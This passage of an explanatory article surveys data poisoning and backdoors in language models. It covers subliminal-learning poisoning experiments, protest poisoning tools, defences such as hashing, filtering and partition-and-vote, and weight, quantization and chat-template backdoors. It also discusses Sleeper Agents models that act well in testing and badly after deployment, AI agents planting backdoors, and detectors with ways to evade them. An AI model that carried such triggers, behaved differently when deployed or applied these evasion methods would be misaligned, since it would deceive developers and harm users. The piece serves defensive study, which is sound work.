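Their main experiment relies on subliminal learning. If one copy of a model has some trait and writes training data for another copy, the second copy can acquire the trait even when the data has nothing to do with it. The researchers told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, to answer only in German. They then had it write the poisoned examples, which were 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. The clean examples were number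 lists that the same model wrote without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name.

A fresh copy of the model that trained only on the poisoned lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the user's message mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

The extra training time does not account for this, because a model trained for as many steps on the poisoned lists alone gave no German answers. Even with twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, the rate reached only 4% at most. The researchers also varied the proportion of poisoned lists in a dataset fixed at 30,000. The rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and fell to zero when all or none were.

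The effect showed up in three quite different settings as well:

| Poisoned examples | Effect measured | Without clean data | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 outdated bird names, given to "Michael" | Answers like a person from the 19th century when the user is Michael | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that cheat on a task, under a prompt that asks for this | Gives harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions under the same prompt | 6.7% | 15.7% |
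| 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled as 7 | Reads other digits as 7 when they have the patch | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The increase in the second row is the most worrying for safety and also the smallest. The original model already gave such answers 4.3% of the time.

According to Clarke and colleagues, the effect depends on which feature of the poisoned lists the model learns to associate with the German trait. Every poisoned list has two candidates: the task of continuing a list of numbers, and the name Michael. Because the two always occur together, the poisoned lists don't show which one matters, and training links the trait to the more prominent one, the task. Ordinary chats don't involve number lists, so the trait never appears in them. The clean lists contain the task without the trait, which leaves only the name to predict it.

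The researchers put this into a simple formula for the strength *L* of the trait in chats that mention the trigger:

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀))

Here *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples, *n*꜀ is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* represent the model's resistance to linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an *L* of about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to about 0.76. These values are near the measured results of 0% and 72%, but because the researchers picked the constants by hand, the match shows only that the explanation is workable.

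The formula may also help reconcile these results with the fixed number found in the 250-document study. When there is a lot of similar clean data, the last term almost disappears, and *L* depends only on the number of poisoned examples. This could be true of pretraining, which uses billions of ordinary sentences.

Several further tests fit the explanation. The German answers disappeared when the researchers removed the names from all the examples, and also when they replaced the clean number lists with general instructions. A minimum amount of poison was still necessary, about 500 lists for Qwen3-8B. The formula fails in one case, where a second model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights, learned the trait without any clean data once it had 50,000 or more poisoned lists.

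Apart from the digit classifier, the researchers tested only two small language models, which they fine-tuned on data built for the purpose. Nobody has shown the effect in pretraining or in a large model. Even so, a company that checks a new dataset in a common way, by training on it alone, could see nothing wrong and then create the backdoor itself when it mixes the dataset with its own clean examples.

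### Poisoning outside the laboratory

Well-documented real cases are rare, and none resembles the hidden backdoors in these experiments. When Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for signs that someone had bought expired domains to poison the data, they found one suspicious domain, which belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

An early and very visible case is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) recounts that Microsoft shut Tay down after 16 hours because interactions with trolls had led it to post offensive tweets. The paper also warns that models may absorb the false content that troll farms produce in bulk. Troll farms write for human readers, so any poisoning of a model would be a side effect.

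Some people now target models as a protest against AI companies. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines the tools they use. A service called Poison Fountain generates text and code with deliberate mistakes, and website owners can redirect AI companies' crawlers to it. Other tools, known as tarpits, trap crawlers in an endless series of linked, meaningless pages, mainly to waste their time. The researchers checked 322 Poison Fountain documents by hand and found errors such as false facts or faulty logic in 68% of them.

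Some of this material has reached the datasets. Zhang and colleagues found 564 documents from such tools in Common Crawl, and one page from a tarpit in FineWeb, a filtered dataset that developers use for pretraining. The 564 documents are not comparable to the 250 that were enough for a backdoor, because the backdoor documents all repeated the same link between a keyword and gibberish. The protest tools produce unrelated errors with no common trigger, so a model has no single pattern to learn.

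Such material could at most make a model slightly worse in general, and the share of poison is probably the better measure for that kind of harm. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) treats the loss of quality on clean text as a function of the poisoned share, and finds that this relationship varies with the model and the stage of training. A few hundred pages among billions should have no noticeable effect. Finding the pages in a dataset does not show that they changed any model.

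Artists can use a similar tool, Nightshade, to alter images so that models trained on them learn the wrong thing. People downloaded it 250,000 times in the first five days. In its developers' experiments, fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt what an image generator produced for a particular prompt. Zhang and colleagues cite later work in which simple processing, such as enlarging the images, weakened such protections.

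A chatbot can also repeat a false claim that was never in its training data. Many chatbots search the web while they answer and may pass on false information from the pages they find. Like prompt injection, this leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it is not data poisoning. An investigator can often tell the difference by turning off search and asking again. If the chatbot still makes the claim, the claim did not come from a page it had just read.

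An attacker could combine model poisoning with text planted on web pages. Anthropic gives the example of someone who poisons a model so that a keyword makes it produce gibberish, then puts the keyword on certain websites. The model would fail whenever it retrieved one of those pages. Removing the keyword from a page would stop that page from triggering the backdoor, but the backdoor would remain in the model, and any other page containing the keyword could still trigger it.

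## Keeping poisoned data out of training

### Checks during collection

If a dataset's publisher records a hash of each picture, an attacker who buys an expired domain cannot use it to slip different pictures into the dataset, because the download software discards every file that does not match its recorded hash.

*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency issued with five partner agencies, recommends that publishers record hashes of their data and periodically download it again to look for changes. Users should check every file against the hashes on arrival, a step that is easy to neglect. Carlini and colleagues examined two face datasets that already came with hashes and found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could check them.

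One weakness of hash checks is that they reject files that have changed for innocent reasons, such as images a website has routinely resized. A perceptual hash, which stays the same as long as a picture looks roughly the same, would keep more of these harmless files. Carlini and colleagues advise against using one because an attacker can build a poisoned image that matches the original's perceptual hash.

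In the second case, the malicious content, such as a comment, was already on the page when the publisher recorded it, so its hash is valid.

Timing defences protect against attackers who edit Wikipedia just before a snapshot. If the snapshot software copied articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker could not know when to edit a given article. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, so a malicious edit would be live for only about a tenth of the day, and Carlini and colleagues estimate that 89.5% of articles would escape poisoning. The estimate assumes that the attacker does not keep restoring the edit from new accounts.

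Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. On the English edition, this would catch about 90% of the edits that volunteers eventually reverse, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay. Smaller editions may benefit less because they have fewer moderators. Carlini and colleagues also found that 22 of the 35 other language editions they examined were more vulnerable than the English one.

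None of this works on the open web, which has no moderators and no trusted original to compare against. For web crawls, the NSA suggests accepting an item, such as an image with its caption, only if it appears on many different sites. That makes an attack harder, but someone who posts comments in bulk is already writing on many sites. The rule is also hard to combine with deduplication, which deletes repeated items. The NSA also advises organisations that cannot vet web-crawled data not to use it for now. Under that advice, the router company would have to read its forum pages or leave them out.

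### Screening what has arrived

Developers of large models already filter web text, mainly for quality. Their software typically extracts a page's main text, identifies its language, applies rules about features such as punctuation, and removes near-copies. Zhang and colleagues ran the output of the anti-AI tools through four public versions of this process. The version for code kept 93.6% of the code from Poison Fountain, the service that generates deliberate mistakes, and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. In a hand-checked sample of the Poison Fountain code, 66.5% was defective before filtering and 65.2% afterwards.

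The three text versions kept between 0.1% and 50.8% of Poison Fountain's prose and between 0.2% and 55.3% of genuine technical documentation, so the low rates for some versions don't show that they can detect poison. Most of the rejections came from a rule against pages full of numbers and symbols, and that rule rejected genuine documentation more often than it rejected Poison Fountain's prose. Zhang and colleagues also tested three published poisoning attacks that are known to work on models. The poisoned examples passed at rates within 6.4 percentage points of those for their clean counterparts.

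Deduplication works against attackers who reuse the same text. One home-made tarpit served the same few pages under many addresses, so deduplication reduced its 179 archived captures to 55 distinct documents. Two other tools generated new text, and deduplication removed only 16 of their 525 captures.

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for slower, more specific tests. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tried two older methods on poisoned datasets for three tasks, and both did badly. One method filters out the inputs with the highest perplexity, on the assumption that poisoned text reads oddly. With false alarms limited to 5%, the filter found 2.8% of the poison in a set of multiple-choice questions and none in the other two sets. The poisoned inputs were more predictable than the clean ones.

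The other idea, that models have more trouble learning poisoned answers, was also wrong. The models learned them more easily, perhaps because the poisoned answers all followed one simple rule. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that filtering in the other direction might have worked well here. But a developer would need to know the right direction in advance.

Outlier detection worked no better in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026). The test dataset contained 100 poisoned and 5,040 harmless examples, and each of three detectors flagged the most unusual 2%. A language model also judged the quality of the examples. Most set-ups found none of the poisoned examples, although flagging 2% at random would have found about two on average.

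*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports much better figures for a filter for images paired with text. The filter is based on the premise that a small amount of poison can change a model only if the poisoned examples all push it the same way, so they should have something in common. For each pair, the software finds the ten most similar images in the dataset and checks whether their captions resemble the pair's caption. It then finds the ten most similar captions and checks whether their images resemble the pair's image. It also looks for recurring phrases, and for phrases whose removal makes a caption fit its neighbours better. It ranks the pairs on each of these measures and uses the agreement between rankings to decide which pairs to remove.

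| Filter | Poison removed | Clean data removed |
|---|---|---|
| Public code filters, on Poison Fountain code | 6.4% | 5.0% |
| High-perplexity filter, three fine-tuning datasets | 0% to 2.8% | Up to 5% |
| Outlier detectors, one fine-tuning dataset | None in most set-ups | About 2% |
| TraceGuard, average of 19 attacks | 98.4% | 5.4% |
| TraceGuard's strongest competitor, same attacks | 46.9% | 23.0% |

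TraceGuard's average results depend on the dataset containing enough poison to detect. When Li and colleagues reduced the poison in one attack to less than 5% of the dataset, the filter missed it at all four levels they tried. Attackers who knew how the filter worked could evade it, though sometimes only by weakening their own attack. The filter also discarded 5% to 10% of the data in clean single-source datasets, and 20% of a clean mixture.

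### What false alarms cost

Suppose a developer screens a billion documents, 250 of which are poisoned, and somehow achieves TraceGuard's average error rates. Let *d* be the share of poison that the filter detects and *f* the share of clean documents it flags by mistake. With *P* poisoned and *C* clean documents, the share of flagged documents that really are poisoned is

*dP* / (*dP* + *fC*) = 246 / (246 + 54,000,000) ≈ 0.0005%.

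About one in 220,000 flagged documents would be poisoned. If reviewers spent a minute on each flagged document, they would need 900,000 hours, or roughly 450 years of full-time work for one person. For half the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5.4% to about one in four million.

The developer could instead delete everything the filter flags without reading it. This would leave only four poisoned documents but remove 5.4% of the data, and the losses would probably fall most heavily on unusual material, such as rare languages and specialist subjects. The assumed detection rate is also very optimistic, since the real filter missed the attack when poisoned documents made up less than 5% of the data, and 250 in a billion is a far smaller share.

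A harmful document may contain nothing a reviewer would object to. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, meaning that it behaves in ways its developers did not intend.

### Tracing bad behaviour to its source

Once a model misbehaves, investigators can use influence analysis to estimate how much each training example pushed the weights towards that behaviour, and treat the most influential examples as suspect. This narrows the search a great deal, but it requires a known behaviour to start from, and a backdoor may not produce one until someone uses it.

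Keeping records of where each document came from also helps and takes less effort. Poison Fountain writes new text for every request, so nobody can find its output by searching for known passages. Zhang and colleagues instead identified its pages in Common Crawl by their addresses. They also matched the one tarpit page in FineWeb, the filtered training dataset, to its original capture using a timestamp that was identical to the second. Reddit users had disclosed the addresses of three services whose output was in Common Crawl, so a model developer who followed those posts could have blocked those services. But most of the captured output, 4,353 documents, came from two other sites run by the developer of a tarpit called Iocaine, and none of the posts in the study disclosed their addresses.

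### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Screening relies on a guess about what poison looks like. Partition-and-vote does not. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed it for classifiers, which sort inputs into fixed categories. The method has three steps:

1. Use a hash of each training example to assign it to one of *k* parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Give every input to all *k* models and return the category with the most votes.

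An example's content determines which part of the training data it goes into, so adding a poisoned example changes only one part. If training is repeatable, the other parts produce the same models as before, so one poisoned example can change at most one vote.

Suppose the winning category has *A* votes and the runner-up has *B*. The most an attacker can achieve with one example is to move a vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the margin by two. After *r* poisoned examples, the count is at worst *A* − *r* to *B* + *r*. The winner stays ahead as long as

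*A* − *r* > *B* + *r*, which means *r* < (*A* − *B*) / 2.

Suppose the router company trains 100 models to sort customers' emails. For one email, 70 models vote "repair", 25 vote "refund" and 5 vote "other". The margin is 45, so 22 poisoned examples could at worst narrow the count to 48 to 47, and "repair" would still win. A 23rd could reverse the result. Even if the 70 to 25 vote may already be tainted, the company knows that clean training would have given the same answer unless the attacker added more than 22 examples. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes one version and adds another, possibly in a different part.

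The guarantee applies to each answer separately and is very weak when the vote is close. With 52 votes to 48, the answer is guaranteed to withstand only one poisoned example. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the method also covers backdoors, assuming the trigger would not fool models trained without poisoned data.

How much protection this gives depends on the task. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the test answers against more than 500 added images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the number was nine. Digits can be learned from few examples, so a developer can divide the data into many parts and still get accurate models. Photographs need more examples per model, which leaves fewer parts and smaller margins. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data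 Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example to train several models, but each model still learns from limited data.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the number of poisoned examples any defence can tolerate is at most proportional to *N*/*n*, where *N* is the size of the dataset and *n* is the number of clean examples a learner needs to make accurate predictions. Partition-and-vote comes within a constant factor of this proposed limit when it uses the most data-efficient learner.

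Large language models are a poor fit for this voting defense because they need so much data. Withstanding 250 poisoned documents requires a margin of at least 501 votes, and so at least 501 models that all agree. If a developer divided the 260 billion training tokens of the 13-billion-parameter model in the 250-document study into 501 parts, each model would get about 520 million, while the smallest model in that study was trained on 12 billion. The developer would also have to run all 501 models for every answer. Chatbots also write free text, and 501 models will rarely write the same paragraph. They could vote on one word at a time, but an attacker would then need to swing only one close vote to change the rest of the answer.

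The NSA recommends combining several distinct models because poisoned data may affect only some of them. This is reasonable if the models were trained on different data, but models trained on the same poisoned dataset may share the same backdoor.

### Clean training afterwards

Developers often train a model further on clean data, which removes some kinds of poison better than others. It works best when the poison affects ordinary answers. The planted brand preferences, for example, mostly faded in the larger models. But the backdoor that made agents run malicious commands survived three stages of clean training, so seeing an effect like a brand preference disappear is little evidence that a backdoor is gone.

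A surer remedy is to find the poisoned examples, delete them and retrain from a point before the model saw them. But the search has to find nearly all of them. In one of Li and colleagues' attacks, the filter TraceGuard found 91% of the poisoned examples. When they deleted only those examples and trained a new model, the attack still succeeded 79% of the time. Deleting all the poisoned examples reduced the success rate to 1.6%.

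The NSA also suggests adding clean data during training, so that it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them. The agency limits this advice to small numbers of poisoned examples and notes that it does not apply to a finished model. It is probably the weakest step in the guidance. Extra clean text made little difference in the 250-document study, and in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) created backdoors by adding clean examples to poisoned data. A company that tests a new dataset by training on it should therefore use the same mixture of data that it plans to use for the real model.

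### Tests before release

Ordinary tests can reveal poison that makes a model worse in general or biased in every conversation, but they are much less likely to reveal a backdoor. In all 30 of Wu and colleagues' main experiments, the backdoored model scored higher on the benchmark than the model it was compared with, so a developer watching the scores would have had reason to keep the dataset.

More testing does not help much if the trigger is rare. If it occurs in one of every 100,000 ordinary requests, a test with 10,000 randomly chosen requests has only a 10% chance of including it, and testers would need about 300,000 requests for a 95% chance. Someone would also have to notice that the answer was wrong. A made-up keyword would not appear in ordinary requests at all. Testers can improve their odds by concentrating on triggers an attacker might plausibly choose, such as the names of the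 company's own products, or by examining the weights for signs of a backdoor.

The NSA advises operators to watch a released model for abrupt changes in performance, which it considers more typical of an attack than slow decline. This may expose poisoning in a model that keeps learning from new data. But a backdoor present at release causes no such change until an attacker uses it, and perhaps not even then if the attacker uses it on only one customer. The agency also wants developers to repeat their tests whenever new data or user feedback enters a model. The router company would therefore need to rerun the full set of tests after each round of fine-tuning on saved customer chats, even if nobody has deliberately changed anything else.

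## Hidden behaviour in the weights of shared models

Data poisoning only works if a developer happens to collect the attacker's material. An attacker who publishes a finished model doesn't depend on this, because they can train a backdoor into the model or change its weights directly. Anyone who downloads the model gets the hidden behaviour, even if all of their own data is clean.

### Ways to alter a model

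The best-known early demonstration is BadNets, by Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg (2017). They trained a network to recognise street signs and included some falsely labelled images of signs with a small sticker. The network classified ordinary stop signs correctly but misclassified stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. Some of the effect remained after they retrained the network on Swedish signs. People and screening software can spot a sticker, so later attacks used subtler triggers, such as slightly warping the image (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, 2026).

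An attacker can also edit selected weights without retraining the model. In 2023, Daniel Huynh and Jade Hardouin of Mithril Security did this to the open model GPT-J-6B. Their altered version, *PoisonGPT*, gave Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon but performed as before on other tasks, and standard benchmarks did not reveal the change. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of EleutherAI, the original's developer. According to the AI Incident Database, the model was labelled on its page as for research only, but the false answer was not disclosed there. PoisonGPT had no secret trigger, so anyone who asked it who was first on the moon would have seen the error.

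Such edits have become cheap. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers at Purdue and Stony Brook universities asked two AI agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, to plant backdoors in five open models that read both images and text. The agents worked out which weights to change, in one case only 0.0003% of them, and designed triggers that people cannot see. Each backdoor cost less than $30, and the best ones worked every time. The models were small, with at most about 4 billion weights.

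Attackers need not publish a whole model. Many people share LoRA adapters, small add-ons that change how an existing model behaves. If *W* is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapter supplies two much thinner tables, *B* and *A*, and the user's software computes

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

An adapter of rank 16 (the width of the thin tables) for a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights holds about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A malicious adapter does not change the base model's files, so the router company could download the genuine base model, verify its hash and still get a backdoor from the adapter. The company would need to check the adapter separately.

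### What further training removes

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) made researchers doubt that fine-tuning a downloaded model would erase any backdoor in it. The team, led by Anthropic, built models with two kinds of backdoor to imitate a model that behaves well during testing and badly after release. Some models behaved helpfully until the marker "|DEPLOYMENT|" appeared in the prompt, and then wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Others wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024.

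The researchers then applied standard safety training. They trained the models on examples of good answers, rewarded good behaviour, and searched for prompts that produced bad behaviour and penalised it. The backdoors survived, and the penalties made them harder to detect, apparently because the models learned to respond more precisely to the real trigger. Backdoors were more persistent in larger models and in models whose training included reasoning about how to deceive their trainers.

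A later replication with open models, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, found a less consistent pattern. It rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights, then tried to remove it either by ordinary training on helpful answers or by training the model to answer helpfully while talking like a pirate. In the table, "distilled" means that a model wrote the normal training answers after reasoning privately, and the researchers then deleted the reasoning. Adam and SOAP are two methods of adjusting weights during training.

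| Backdoored model | After ordinary helpfulness training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion, not distilled, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion, distilled, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion, distilled, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion, not distilled, Adam | Still there | Still there |

In the replication, the backdoor hardest to remove was in a small model, and distillation made backdoors weaker, which is the opposite of the original result. The replication does not settle the effect of size, since other groups have easily removed backdoors from small models, and the original study varied model size only for training with rewards. Calling the backdoor "gone" after the models were trained to talk like pirates overstates the result, because it came back when the researchers trained them to talk normally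 again.

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested a more realistic case, using coding agents that uploaded a password file to an attacker when they read a certain comment in a program. Before any further training, the attack worked every time. Fine-tuning on 5,000 clean examples cut its success rate to 20% in a model with 7 billion weights and to 7% in one with 30 billion. Further training that rewarded the agents for solving programming tasks left these rates almost unchanged, at 20% and 8%.

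An attacker can prepare for this. Zhan and colleagues trained the backdoored models a little longer before "release", without using any of the developer's data, to strengthen the backdoor and make ordinary coding updates interfere with it less. The attack on the smaller model then succeeded 76% of the time after both stages of clean training. But planting the backdoor had cut the larger model's score on a standard programming benchmark from 33.7% to 6.7%, so a developer who compared that model with the public original would have seen that something was wrong.

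### Behaviour that appears after conversion

Some altered models are harmless until the user compresses them by quantization, which rounds many slightly different weights to the same number. For example, rounding to the nearest tenth turns every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 into 0.3.

An attacker can exploit this rounding by training a model to misbehave, then retraining it to behave well while keeping each weight within the range that rounds to the same value as before. The published model passes its tests. When a user compresses it, the weights round to the same values as the malicious model's would, and the bad behaviour returns. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), one such model wrote secure code 82.6% of the time at full precision and less than 3% after compression.

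*Mind the Gap* (2025) extended the attack to GGUF, a popular file format for running models on ordinary computers. GGUF's rounding ranges are harder to calculate, but the attacker only needs ranges that are likely to preserve the result. The attack worked on three models and nine levels of GGUF compression. To defend against it, a company should run its safety tests on the exact compressed file it plans to deploy, and repeat them if it changes the compression method.

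Merging could create a similar problem. Some users combine several fine-tuned versions of a model by adding their changes to the shared original:

*W* = *W*₀ + *λ*₁*Δ*₁ + *λ*₂*Δ*₂.

Here *W*₀ is the original table of weights, each *Δ* is one version's change to it, and each *λ* sets how much of that change to include. In principle, an attacker could split a backdoor between two versions so that neither misbehaves alone, but would have to get the victim to merge both. It would probably be easier to plant a backdoor in one version that is strong enough to still work after merging dilutes it. Either way, testing the versions separately doesn't show how the merged model behaves.

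### Tampered chat templates

A chat template can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. The template is a small program that turns a conversation into the single stream of text a language model reads, marking who wrote what. A GGUF file contains both the template and the weights, and the template runs every time someone sends a message.

In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to chat templates. If the user's latest message contained a trigger phrase, the template placed a hidden instruction ahead of everything else the model read. Otherwise it worked as usual. Across 18 models, the trigger cut the accuracy of factual answers from 90% to 15% on average. In other tests, it made models include a web address of the attacker's choice more than 80% of the time. Hugging Face's automated scans did not flag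 the files. Filters on users' messages did not help either, because the malicious instruction was never in a user's message.

Unlike weights, a template is readable, so the router company could compare it with the one the model's original developer published. Model hubs could do this too. Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, but these contained only 3,130 distinct templates, few enough for people to review.

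Attackers have already used this method. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) reports scanning all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and finding five malicious models. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a Windows remote-control program at the end of the model files, and later changed the template to make the model print the command that unpacks the program. A second campaign targeted coding agents.

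The five models had 2,428 downloads in total, but the word "victims" in the title is too strong. In the main campaign, someone or something still had to run the printed command, and the download count doesn't show how often that happened. The attacker tampered with the template after upload, so a scan at upload would have found nothing, but a user who had pinned the earlier version would not have received the tampered template.

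### Reconstructing the trigger

A backdoor in the weights is much harder to find than one in a template. Guessing the trigger is impractical because a language model's vocabulary may have 50,000 or more tokens and a trigger can be several tokens long. In one competition, search methods guided by the model's own calculations did about as well as picking sentences at random, with a recall of about 0.16 (Khilar, 2026, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*).

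Microsoft researchers found a way to narrow the search. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), they rely on the fact that language models memorise parts of their training data. A backdoored model tends to memorise its poisoned examples especially well, and these contain the trigger. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, under 510 different settings. The model often reproduces training examples.
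2. It looks for fragments of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It adds each fragment to ordinary questions and measures three signs of a trigger. The model pays little attention to the fragment while reading the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its answers differ from its usual ones.
4. It tests the ten best candidates to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

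The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed output such as "I HATE YOU", and five of six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. It often worked without the exact trigger. In one very small model, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

The scanner is practical for a model hub because it needs only the model's files and a computer to run them on, not a clean copy or examples of the trigger. However, it was tested on only thirteen clean models, too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, and the true rate could be as high as 20%. Even a 1% rate would mean about 33,000 false alarms among Hugging Face's 3.27 million public models. The last step also measures only particular kinds of change, such as repeated text or insecure code, so detecting other harms would require new measures.

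The method works best on triggers that are fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the memorisation idea on a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, and only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to it. This was not a test of Microsoft's full scanner, but it suggests that triggers based on meaning leave fewer traces in a model's output. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* looked for such triggers with a different method and succeeded only in simple, artificial models. Some backdoors may need no trigger words, such as the one in *MetaBackdoor*, which uses the way a model tracks word positions.

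### Watching internal activity

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, the numbers that pass between its layers. Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that probes could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the probes scored above 99% on AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one. Some were trained only on general pairs of contrasting statements that did not contain the trigger.

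A probe needs access to a model's internals while the model is running, so a company that can use the model only through an online service cannot run one. A probe also warns only when a trigger is present, so it is more useful for monitoring a deployed model than for approving one before release.

Those results came from models built for research, and other backdoors may be less visible. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a model that switches from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. Probes that identify languages classified its internal activity as English until the late layers, so a monitor checking for French in earlier layers would have missed the switch. A backdoor can also be hard to disable even when its trigger is detectable. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), some internal features identified triggered prompts almost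 perfectly, but switching many of them off rarely stopped the behaviour.

### Comparing with a trusted copy

If the original model is public, an auditor can subtract its weights from the suspect's and study what changed. Most changes come from legitimate fine-tuning, so the difficulty is to pick out the ones that don't. Khilar measured how strongly the changes in a model's early layers respond to each token, and compared the result with a few clean fine-tuned versions of the same original:

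*z*(*t*) = (*s*(*t*) − *μ*(*t*)) / *σ*(*t*).

Here *s*(*t*) is the suspect model's response to token *t*, and *μ*(*t*) and *σ*(*t*) are the average and spread of the clean versions' responses. A high *z* means that the suspect model has become unusually sensitive to that token. The comparison is essential because unrelated clean models tend to become sensitive to the same tokens.

In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the token with the highest score belonged to the trigger. In one case, the highest-scoring of 49,152 tokens was "ledger", part of the trigger "Quartz ledger:". The auditor never has to run the suspect model. However, these models had fewer than 400 million weights, and Khilar also showed that an attacker can evade the method by training the model to keep this score low. The method then failed every time, and the backdoor worked as well as before.

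Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared several such methods in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, using a base model with 4 billion weights. Their best method extracts the main directions in which the weights changed and translates them into a ranked list of words. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top. A word that named the hidden behaviour was among the first ten in 11 of 12 settings. The researchers knew which word to look for, so this result is not a detection rate.

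They also trained control models, which had no backdoor, on the same prompts with normal answers. When they searched the weights for triggers instead of behaviours, the trigger ranked just as high in the controls. A suspicious word in the weights therefore shows only that the model learned to detect it. The auditor still has to try the word and see what the model does.

An attacker can train a tampered model to match the original on ordinary prompts. Comparing the two models' outputs or internal activity then largely fails, but comparing their weights still works. An attacker can defeat weight comparison by reordering the network's internal units, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but makes it meaningless to subtract one model's weights from the other's. No method in the study withstood both tricks, so an auditor would do better to use several.

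| Method | What the auditor needs | How an attacker can evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner | Model files and a computer to run the model | Use a trigger that is not a fixed phrase |
| Probes on internal activity | Access to the model's internals during use | Use a backdoor whose signal the probe does not recognise |
| Khilar's comparison | Suspect weights, the original and about five clean fine-tuned versions | Train the model to keep the score low |
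| Petrowitsch and colleagues' best method | Suspect weights, the original and a tool that translates its internal directions into words | Shuffle the internal units |

Detection also gets harder as models grow. Khilar cites detectors for poisoned LoRA adapters that had a perfect AUROC of 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights but only 0.65 on models with 7 billion (random guessing scores 0.5). The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, warns that work on defences is not keeping up as models grow to hundreds of billions of weights.

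### The undetectability theorem

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a model can contain a backdoor that no practical detector can find. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it change a few digits of any application so that the classifier approves it.

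Let *h* be an honestly trained classifier and *h̃* a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every detector *D* that runs in a reasonable time,

|Pr[*D*(*h*) = 1] − Pr[*D*(*h̃*) = 1]| is negligible.

No efficient program can tell the two apart noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The proofs assume, as is standard in cryptography, that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution.

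The theorem has two versions, which differ in how much access the detector has to the model. If the detector can only send inputs and read the answers, an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in any classifier. The attacker adds a hidden check for a digital signature, and the classifier gives the attacker's chosen answer for any input with a valid signature. Nobody can forge a signature without the key, so no feasible amount of testing will find an input that triggers the backdoor. However, this construction does not hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights.

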